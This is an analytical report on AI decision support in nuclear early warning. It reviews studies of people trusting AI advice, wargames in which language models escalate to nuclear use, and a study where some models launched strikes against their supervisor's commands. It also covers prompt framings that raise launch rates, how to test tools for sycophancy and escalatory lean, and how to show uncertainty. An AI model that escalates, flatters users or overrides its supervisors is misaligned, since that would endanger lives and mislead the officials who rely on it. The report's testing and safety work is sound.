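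The two sides are also partly measuring different things. Reliance is how far people follow advice, and it leads to escalation only when the advice is to use force. The North Korean experiment included an AI that wrongly recommended a strike, but none that recommended waiting while the indicators looked alarming. The same trusting participants might have launched less often if the AI had advised waiting. Distrust made the Israeli soldiers more restrained because the software was recommending strikes, but distrust of software that correctly identified a missile warning as false could get people killed.

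The direct evidence supports only the claim that wrong advice to use force can persuade some people who would otherwise have held back. *Devil on the Shoulder* makes a broader claim. Whether AI support makes leaders more likely to escalate overall also depends on what the systems tend to recommend. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports frequent nuclear threats, but the models in those simulations made the decisions themselves, with no human to accept or reject them.

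AI could also lead to more destruction even if commanders don't over-rely on it. Shereshevsky argues that armies have often held back partly because they could not find enough targets. If analysts once identified 100 lawful targets a year and software identifies 50 a day, commanders could carefully review each one and still attack far more targets than before. He presents this as theory, and it applies less to nuclear strikes, which planners prepare long in advance, than to the conventional war that might precede them.

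### A head of state under threat

No experiment has studied a head of state who believes that missiles are on the way, and none is likely to. Even researchers who run crisis games with experienced players tend to study other questions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from 2023 for people with at least ten years in national security, but these varied what players knew about a rival's AI and did not test how they responded to AI advice.

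Designers should allow for the possibility that a president will be easier to mislead than the West Point cadets were. The cadets had practised the task minutes earlier and could check the advice by eye. A president may have rarely rehearsed a nuclear decision and will have no way to inspect an infrared track.

Distrust of machines may not help either, because the president will probably hear the assessment from a general. The Israeli soldiers were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human officers. If an officer presents an AI's conclusion as their own, the president may trust it as much as the officer's own judgement, as commanders apparently did with the false report about the Chinese ship. Advisers also have their own leanings. Research on American presidents associates hawkish groups of advisers with more conflictual foreign policies, and such a group could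 easily interpret an ambiguous AI assessment to fit its views.

The threat will also affect the decision, with or without AI. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans in which psychological biases raised support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American military deaths rose. Pogrebna and Paul, in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, likewise warn that mental shortcuts become especially dangerous in crises. Survey respondents are a poor stand-in for a president, who has more information and far more responsibility, but there is no evidence that high office removes these tendencies.

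Using 8%, 18% or 31% as the probability that a president follows a wrong warning would be false precision. A reviewer can instead test the process at both extremes. One test is to assume that the president believes whatever the software reports, and check what would then stop a launch on a false alarm. The other is to assume that the president ignores the software, and check whether the remaining evidence would be enough to prevent a launch when the software has correctly classified the alarm as false.

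## Testing whether the AI's advice leans toward escalation

The harm from trusting an AI adviser depends on what it tends to advise. If radar has found nothing yet, a warning summary could accurately include either "radar has not confirmed the launch" or "radar confirmation is pending", but the second implies that confirmation will come. Advice also leans toward escalation when a list of options gives less space to waiting than to strikes, or when a risk assessment describes what an enemy strike would destroy but omits the chance that the alarm is false.

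None of these is a factual error, so an accuracy test would not find them, but they can still change how confident an official needs to be before acting. If a summary describes the dangers of waiting vividly enough, an official who would otherwise have required 99.9% confidence before launching may settle for 99%, even though nobody has decided to lower the threshold.

The AI tool needs to be tested separately from its users, even if it only summarises information. When a crew escalates too far in an exercise, observers can't easily tell whether the tool's advice leaned toward escalation or the crew relied too heavily on balanced advice. A cautious crew could also hide a lean by disregarding advice that a more trusting crew would follow.

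### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The best-known evidence of a lean toward escalation comes from games in which language models play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

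Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident was told it was accidental.

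In 95% of the games, at least one side escalated to limited nuclear use (a tactical strike on a military target) or beyond. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening the other's cities.

| Share of each model's games | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
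| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The widely reported 95% figure may overstate how often weapons were fired, because two of the steps above limited use are only threats. Payne mentions three times a state made such a threat without earlier nuclear use. The figure also counts games rather than decisions. Models made about 650 choices, and Payne lists only 28 at this level that left the opponent a turn to respond. The opponent backed down after four of them.

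All-out war was even rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the rules largely explain it, because a concession gave territory to the opponent, territory decided the winner, and casualties did not affect who won.

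GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached limited nuclear use or higher 17% of the time and lost all four games against the other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the accompanying stories. One deadline scenario included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, and another included a statement that defeat could mean the leader's execution and that "all options must be considered". He also mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline was enforced. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

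The models' written reasoning is useful mainly as a warning against trusting cautious language. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a nuclear strike and won the prize, a mining concession. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened its opponent's cities on the same turn. But Claude also reasoned as a reviewer would hope. When told that a nuclear attack was imminent, it noted significant gaps in the intelligence, and its first move was to pull its forces back.

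### Keay's simulated war over Taiwan

*From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) found much less nuclear use with a different design. GPT-5.1 controlled both sides in a simulated war over Taiwan in 2030. Each of four versions was run 100 times, with variations in conditions such as alliance cohesion and leaders' appetite for risk. In the baseline version, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of runs and China in about 15%, and 2% ended in catastrophic escalation. Two other versions built nuclear first use into the scenario. In the one where the United States struck the Chinese invasion force at the outset, 13.7% of runs ended in a general nuclear exchange.

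In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Keay writes that nuclear first use tends to come when a side is about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its state is in danger of collapse, and that it usually stays limited.

He adds that exercises with people support this finding. Keay and Peters (2026), in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, describe one with 15 participants, in which the American team used nuclear weapons on the final turn as its conventional munitions and jet fuel ran out. In surveys afterwards, every participant agreed that imminent conventional defeat could justify first use. But Keay and Peters gave the model data from this exercise, along with their own theory of escalation, before running the main simulations, so the agreement between people and model should count as little more than one source of evidence.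 Keay and Peters also use the results to argue for more American theatre nuclear weapons. Sceptical readers will want to see that conclusion supported by a model without their theory in its instructions.

The gap between Payne's 95% and Keay's 5% to 15% is probably due more to the study designs than to the models. Payne's models competed under rules that rewarded the model that escalated further, while Keay instructed a single model to weigh escalation against restraint. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a real adviser would recommend a strike.

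### From the 2024 wargames to newer models

In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models went through simulated 14-day crises, choosing from 27 preset actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

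In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then compared their choices with those of language models simulating the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly in individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, but it has no human comparison. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. In crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended use less than 2% of the time.

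Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got very different results by casting nine models as advisers to a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt presented the crisis as an academic game, included the line "your leadership expects you to WIN", and made a launch certain to succeed. Five models launched in most runs of every version of the scenario, even when their side was already winning. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs.

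All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, reached nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's, and launched in 93% to 100% of runs in Touchent's. These figures don't establish how escalatory GPT-5.2 is, because the lean depends on the model together with its instructions. A published score for a model is therefore weak evidence about a tool built on it.

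Models may also lean less toward escalation when they analyse events than when they have to win a game. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models assessed a real war as it escalated, and none predicted direct fighting between major nuclear powers. This is some reassurance about their summaries and forecasts, but it is little evidence of which options the same models would list for a decision-maker.

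### A test with matched scenarios

Testers should run the tool exactly as its users will, with the same hidden instructions, documents and software connections. Before running each scenario, they should write down what the evidence supports and which steps the organisation's thresholds allow. Some scenarios should justify a forceful step. Otherwise, a tool that always recommends waiting would pass, even though it might play down a real attack. GPT-5.2 showed this kind of bias in Payne's study, where its forecasts tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be.

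The testers then make several versions of each scenario that differ in one respect.

| What the testers change | What should stay the same | What may legitimately differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording or language | Probability of attack, options, recommendation | Phrasing |
| Which side the tool advises | Advice to two identical states | Advice that reflects real forces or doctrine |
| A deadline | Probability of attack, waiting as an option | The cost of waiting |
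| The user's stated preference | All of the substance | An acknowledgement of the preference |
| Nothing | All of the substance | Phrasing |

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's advice. Touchent found that telling one model to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for two other models, with no significant effect on the rest. Since a threat to survival can be a real reason to act, a stricter test would change only the tone, for example by replacing "launched" with "unleashed".

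Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different doctrines, and some models cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. To keep doctrine from affecting the comparison, testers can start with two fictional states that have identical forces and swap their roles. They can then use real names and ask regional specialists whether any difference fits known doctrine.

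A deadline can change the best action, because an option may expire, but it can't change the evidence. The tool's estimate of the probability of an attack therefore shouldn't rise when testers add "you have six minutes". For launch under attack, this is the most important version of the test, because there will always be a deadline.

**Flattery.** Testers can run each scenario with no stated preference, then with an official who favours striking, and then with one who favours waiting. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers a formal model of what is at stake. Two users start with estimates that differ by Δμ. The tool shifts its message by β towards each user's leaning, and the users expect a shift of β̂ and discount it. If each gives the advice a weight w, the gap between them changes by

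w × [2(β − β̂) − Δμ]

Suppose two officials put the probability of attack at 20% and 60%, and each averages their estimate with the tool's, not suspecting flattery. If the tool honestly gave both the same estimate, the gap between them would halve from 40 points to 20. If it shifted its estimate 10 points towards each official's view, the gap would shrink only to 30, and a shift of more than 20 points would leave them further apart than they started. Each would also think that a neutral source had supported them. A president using the tool alone would have no colleague's answer to compare with, and so could not detect the flattery without a test.

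Tests need many runs because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In the benchmark, five runs of the same prompt all produced the same answer for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a tool recommends a nuclear option 10% of the time, five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and 30 runs will miss it 4% of the time. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 18% takes about 300 runs of each version. Testers should spread these over many scenarios, because 300 runs of one scenario are weak evidence about how the tool will behave in others.

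Raters who don't know which version they are reading can score the outputs by recording which options appear, how much space each gets, which risks are missing and whether waiting for confirmation is among the options. Jensen and colleagues could not measure such omissions because their models chose from a fixed list that did not include asking for more information. Checking only for false statements can miss escalatory advice. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, one model reached the maximum escalation score with few detected lies by justifying coercion in legal and institutional language.

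### Results that should bar a tool

A tool should not advise in a crisis if it even once recommends using or threatening nuclear weapons when the evidence falls short of the written threshold for that step. One failure in 300 test runs is enough to rule it out, because a leader will see only one run and won't know whether that run is a failure. A tool with no failures in 300 runs could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

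The same bar should apply if the recommendation moves from restraint to force, or from conventional to nuclear force, because of the user's preference, the language or a change of tone. It should also apply if identical runs give both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. All eight models in the benchmark did this on 13% to 42% of crisis prompts, so none of them would pass. Experts disagree about hard scenarios too, and Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to compare with the models' answers. But a leader can hear experts disagree, whereas a single run of a tool doesn't show that another run might give different advice. Consistency isn't enough either, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

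Lesser faults may be repairable. If a tool tends to leave waiting off its list of options, its designers can require the list to include it and then test the tool again. A tool that changes its emphasis but never its facts might still be used to retrieve documents, provided that people write the summary. A pass applies only to the version tested, so the tool must be tested again whenever its model is updated.

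### Exploring escalation before a crisis

A tool that fails as a crisis adviser may still help planners in peacetime. Keay argues that nuclear strategy is based on a few historical crises and a limited number of human games, so refusing to use AI would mean relying on narrower evidence. A model can run hundreds of variations of a scenario and show planners paths they had not considered. In the version of his scenario with a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam, the United States sometimes did better by continuing to fight conventionally than by retaliating with nuclear weapons. Planners can examine that idea without believing any of the percentages.

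Keay's co-author Robert Peters would go further. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he wants commanders to have a model estimate how China would respond to each strike option during a war, as one input among several. In his hypothetical example, an American conventional attack on a Chinese naval base carries a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. He argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there is no record to check the predictions against, and framing sentences alone moved one model's recommendations by 8 points. A commander could easily take 12% as a measurement when a differently worded question would have given 5% or 20%.

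Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games between models as wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study how people judge and decide under pressure, while games between models produce data only about models. They also plausibly suggest that models lean toward escalation because of their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's responses and analyse the transcripts afterwards.

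Their objection is strong against reading Payne's or Keay's results as a forecast of how leaders would behave. It is weaker against testing an AI adviser, because the tester wants to know how the model itself behaves. Even so, playing a leader who must win is a different task from briefing one, and none of these studies measured what people did after reading the model's advice. Payne's games give designers a reason to include deadlines in their tests, but they can't be used to set a pass mark.

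Models used in peacetime need the test too. A president may see strike options years after planners drafted them with a model's help, and by then nobody may remember which options the model left out.

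## Showing uncertainty to decision-makers

Even a tool with no bias toward escalation can leave people more certain of an attack than the evidence justifies. To prevent this, a designer has to decide which uncertainties to show, in what form, to whom and when. In most experiments on these choices, showing uncertainty changed how sure people felt or how readily they followed the machine, but didn't make them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

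One likely reason is that people often had no better information to rely on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which users also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence, so their decisions did not improve. A duty officer with a second sensor has another source to consult, so the display should pair each uncertainty with something the reader can check.

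### Which doubts to display

A single confidence score merges several doubts that call for different responses.

| Source of doubt | Example | Useful response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor error | The satellite sometimes mistakes sunlight for a rocket motor | Look at a different type of sensor |
| Model confidence | The software rates "missile" only slightly above "space launch" | Have an analyst examine the raw data |
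| Disagreement between sources | The satellite reports a launch, but a radar that should see it does not | Find out which one is wrong |
| Missing evidence | The radar cannot see the object yet | Wait, if the option to act will still be open |
| Unfamiliar input | Nobody tested the software with the sun at this angle | Ignore the score and use the direct feeds |

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the US Department of Energy, distinguishes randomness that no further data can remove from gaps in a model's knowledge that more information might fill. In a crisis, waiting can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. The review also describes an experiment with software that flagged cases likely to divide experts and presented arguments for the competing answers. Experts using it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases.

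Explaining an AI's uncertainty does not always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in decisions made with AI advice. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

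### Probability words

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant a 65 percent chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

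American agencies now have a standard vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, assigns a range to each term:

| Almost no chance | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Roughly even chance | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5% | 5–20% | 20–45% | 45–55% | 55–80% | 80–95% | 95–99% |

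The standard works poorly if readers see only the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. With words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to the table of definitions, or a pop-up when readers pointed at the word, helped much less.

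That measure was harsh because it penalised people whose ranges were narrower than the official one but entirely inside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, removed the penalty and found an overlap of 82% when numbers appeared in brackets, 60% when people had either the link or the pop-up, and 51% when they had words alone. The formats ranked in the same order as before. Most participants were Australian civilians, but Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2025 study in which intelligence analysts also interpreted both words and visual displays inconsistently.

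Another problem is that allies define probability words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, NATO uses "likely" for 60–90%, so an 85% chance is "likely" in a NATO report and "very likely" in an American one.

For nuclear warning, the American scale also stops too early at both ends. It includes neither of the illustrative thresholds used earlier, which were 0.2% belief in an attack for convening a conference and 99.9% for a launch. An officer could correctly call an attack "almost certain" at odds between 19 to 1 and 99 to 1, although the launch threshold is about 1,000 to 1. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also reports that when people interpret probability words, they tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. An "almost no chance" warning could therefore cause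 more alarm than its writer intended.

"High confidence" is worse than any of these terms, because it may describe how likely the event is or how strong the evidence is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. But researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), using information up to 2019, found that analysts and senior readers were still confused. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default. The researchers considered replacing confidence levels. A warning centre could replace them with a list of which sensors have reported and which have not.

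### Numbers, ranges and pictures

Expressing probabilities as numbers prevents some misunderstandings, but American intelligence has been slow to do it. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976. The agency graded its confidence in the sources separately, using letters, but it later discontinued the trial.

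Confidence percentages look exact even when readers disagree about what they measure. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she would not need to. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But in an experiment with 5,151 people, the same researchers found that percentages produced the lowest initial trust of the formats they tested.

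The formats and confidence ratings had only small effects. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Learning whether the answer was right, however, changed people's trust a great deal. Each person saw only one short conversation and had nothing at stake.

**Frequencies**, such as "one in 20", can make a base rate easier to grasp. The evidence that frequencies work better than percentages is inconclusive, according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026). Frequencies also carry a risk specific to nuclear warning, because "One in 20 alerts like this is an attack" sounds as if it is based on a historical record, and no such record exists.

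Ranges represent uncertain inputs more accurately than single estimates, but people may not base their decisions on them. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), a forecaster's stated confidence influenced decisions even when people could also see the numerical uncertainty. The influence was strongest near the point where the right decision changed. An officer's confident tone could likewise influence decisions most when the evidence is close to a threshold.

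**Pictures** can hide the comparison that the reader needs. Markus and colleagues asked 104 people, about half of them students, to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked the possible replies and showed either decimal scores or traffic lights. It ranked the wrong reply first for two of the ten emails, and the better format was different each time:

| Scores of the wrong and the right reply | Traffic lights | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
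| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

The red light probably discouraged people from choosing the right reply, and the scores made a near tie look like a ranking. Two emails are too few to settle which format is better, but they show how much depends on where the designer sets the boundary between colours. If a display turned red at 50% belief in an attack, officers could see the same red at 51% and at 99.9%.

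A number or range with a short, plain description of what it measures is best for most purposes. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites research in which combining words with numbers helped people reason about probability. It also cites a warning that numbers can give an illusion of precision.

### Language models that voice doubt

AI summaries pose a further problem because the language model's wording determines how uncertainty is expressed. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concluded that language models systematically failed to represent their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely on wrong answers. Newer models use probability words more sensibly. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but most of their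 numbers were higher. They put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people, who tend to split between readings near zero and near 50%. If a model converted an analyst's "possible" into a number for a fusion system, it could raise the apparent probability of an attack without adding any evidence.

An expression of doubt can be sensibly worded and still be inaccurate or unhelpful to the reader. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a map of the supporting and opposing arguments with a score for each, or shading on uncertain words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

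| Display | Final answers correct | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty shown | 66% | 67% | 56% |
| One score | 62% | 66% | No significant change |
| Map of arguments | 65% | 67% | 32% |
| Shaded words | 65% | 73% | No significant change |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because the unshaded words looked safe. People who saw the map, which laid out the arguments for and against an answer, checked outside sources less often. This result is more worrying for a warning centre, because a careful designer might build a similar display. Staff could likewise rely on a display of contrary evidence instead of looking at the radar.

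*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of AI answers without improving accuracy. If every statement in a warning summary is hedged, officers may discount the true warnings as much as the false ones. Naming the missing evidence is better than adding "may" and "possibly" to each sentence.

### Calibration

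The Defense Innovation Unit wants a confidence score with every output of its threat software, so designers will often have to decide what to do with one. The least they should ask is whether the score is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence agrees with how often the statement proves true. Evaluators check this by grouping test cases by their scores. These results are invented:

| Stated confidence that an object is a missile | Test cases | Actual missiles | Share |
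| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 500 | 305 | 61% |
| 80% | 500 | 395 | 79% |
| 98% | 500 | 430 | 86% |

The tool is well calibrated at 60% and 80% but overconfident at 98%, where it is wrong 14% of the time instead of 2%. Developers could correct this by displaying 86% whenever the tool produces 98%. The correction would work only while real cases resembled the test cases, including in the proportion that were missiles.

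Nobody can produce this table for nuclear attack. No state has detected a real nuclear missile attack, so every past warning of one has been false. A developer who calibrated a tool on real warnings would have to correct every score to zero, and the tool could then never report an attack. Developers can get more cases by simulating attacks, but these can only show how well the tool recognises the kinds of attack its designers imagined.

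A narrower claim is easier to calibrate. For example, evaluators can check a score for "this object is a ballistic missile" against missile tests and space launches. Very high scores still need a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 such identifications are wrong, evaluators would need to test the tool on about 3,000 representative cases and find no errors.

### What to show instead of a score for attack

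Listing the test conditions with an accuracy figure shows the officer which situations the figure covers. For an officer assessing a possible launch at dawn, "correct on 192 of 200 test launches, none of them at dawn" is more useful than "96% accurate".

**Distance from known data** is a measure of how much the current input differs from the test cases. Software can compare features such as brightness, speed and trajectory with those of earlier events and display the closest matches. This would help with a new kind of natural false alarm, but not with a realistic fake. For example, the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 would have closely resembled known data.

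**Provenance** could have exposed that error if the display had shown that the data came from a test program, not live sensors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites findings that linking a summary to its sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak. Checking sources also takes effort, and Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted that they might skip it in a hurry. They preferred to see an excerpt from the source next to the claim. A warning display should show such excerpts, and it should count two reports as one source if they rely on the same intercept or sensor.

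**The strongest contrary evidence** needs a prominent place because people may not look for it. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) re-analysed a simulation with five crews of licensed nuclear plant operators and found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an explanation one already holds. Telling experts about the bias may not be enough. In *Nuclear Emergency Decision Support*, Argyris and French (2017) describe supporting an exercise in which scientific experts devised national emergency plans. They found that experts could be unaware of such biases yet confident that the biases would not mislead them.

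The layout of the Delphi display is designed to reduce confirmation bias. Weaver, Gwynne and St. John (2018) designed the first version to help deepwater oil drilling crews recognise "kicks", which are dangerous flows of fluid into the well. It shows the main indicators alongside all the plausible explanations for their combined readings, from critical failures to less serious events. Crews can see how the indicators relate to each explanation, so they are less likely to settle on one too early. Weaver and colleagues also sketched a version for nuclear power plants. They call the early evaluations promising but preliminary, so the display's effect on real decisions is still unproven.

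A warning centre could use the same layout to list an attack, a missile test, a space launch, sunlight on clouds and a data fault, with the readings that fit or contradict each. The drilling display reminds people of disasters they might overlook. A nuclear warning already makes everyone think of the disaster, so the warning centre's display would have to remind them of harmless explanations instead. The list also needs an entry for "cause unknown", because few people in 1980 would have thought to include a faulty chip.

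### One warning shown two ways

Suppose that software detects five rising heat sources over a missile field. All the figures here are illustrative. The first version of the display has one line:

**98% confidence: attack**

A classifier score of 98% for "attack" can correspond to a much lower chance of attack. If developers trained and calibrated the classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, the score reflects a base rate of one half. If only one in a thousand assessed events is an attack, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 5%. A classifier also divides its confidence among only the categories developers gave it. If none of them covers sunlight on clouds, it will assign the sunlight to another category, possibly with a high score.

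The second version separates the observation from the conclusion:

| Item | Display at 02:33 |
| --- | --- |
| Observation | Five rising heat sources over one missile field, first seen at 02:31 |
| Chance of attack | About 5%, assuming a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Range 0.5% to 33% for base rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Independent sources | One: infrared satellite. The fusion alert uses the same data |
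| Missing confirmation | Radar cannot see the objects yet, so its silence is not evidence |
| Familiarity | No test cases with the sun this low |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Sunlight on high clouds can look like this, and all other missile fields are quiet |
| Next check | Radar at 02:40. A detection would raise 5% to about 83%. No detection would lower it to about 0.05% |

The range is useful because officials can compare it with the threshold for each step. Under the earlier illustrative thresholds, a 5% chance justifies convening a conference and starting bomber engines. Dispersing forces requires 20%, so officials who think the base rate is 1 in 100 would already disperse them, and those who think it is 1 in 1,000 would not. They could debate dispersal without reconsidering launch, because the whole range is far below the 99.9% required for launch and would remain so even after a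 radar detection.

The last line makes it harder for officers to change their standards under pressure. They know before 02:40 how the radar result should affect their belief, so they are less free to explain away an empty screen. The figures assume that the radar is working, independent of the satellite and as accurate as the sensors in the earlier examples. If staff can't defend those assumptions, the display should show only the direction of the change, without numbers.

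### Who should see what, and when

The duty crew needs every line of this display, along with the direct sensor feeds. They should record their own reading of the feeds before the software's estimate appears, as the West Point cadets did before receiving advice. A commander needs the same facts but less detail about the sensors, and should see any disagreement between command posts. Averaging a 5% estimate and an 80% estimate into 43% would hide the most important fact, that one post has probably made a mistake.

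The president will probably hear the warning by telephone, so a good display has to make sense when read aloud: "One satellite reports five possible launches. Nothing has confirmed them. Radar can check in seven minutes. The evidence does not support launching." This wording leaves out the 5%, which the briefer can give if asked, but includes the lack of confirmation and what it means for the decision. Otherwise, a frightened leader would have to work out what a single-source warning means.

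Crews need some information about an AI tool's uncertainty long before an alarm. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did. A crew that has watched a tool succeed hundreds of times may therefore disregard a low confidence score. Exercises should show crews which kinds of input make the tool fail.

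During an alarm, the display should show what has changed and why. An estimate could rise to 30% because a sensor has detected something or because an official has raised the base rate, and only the first is new sensor evidence. ODNI already requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones.

### How the doubt gets lost

A display can contain every relevant doubt and still fail to convey it. "4.7%" would be false precision when the base rate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and "about 5%" can also mislead if the range beside it is in small print. Argyris and French cite repeated findings that people focus on the most noticeable information and overlook other relevant information. The range should therefore be as large and prominent as the central figure. Where the range crosses a threshold, the display should show which step is in dispute.

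Showing every possible caveat would also be a problem. Dreslin and Baweja warn that overly complex displays can become less useful even though they are more transparent. A simple test for including an item is whether a different value would change what the reader does next. By this test, a display for a president would leave out sensor temperature, which a technician may need.

Caveats are most likely to be lost when a report is passed upward. "Satellite only, radar not yet in range" can become "unconfirmed launch" in one summary and "launch" in the next, without anyone deciding to remove the doubt. Official estimates have also expressed confidence in terms that readers could not interpret. Researchers at the National Intelligence University list the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction among those that used such terms without explaining them.

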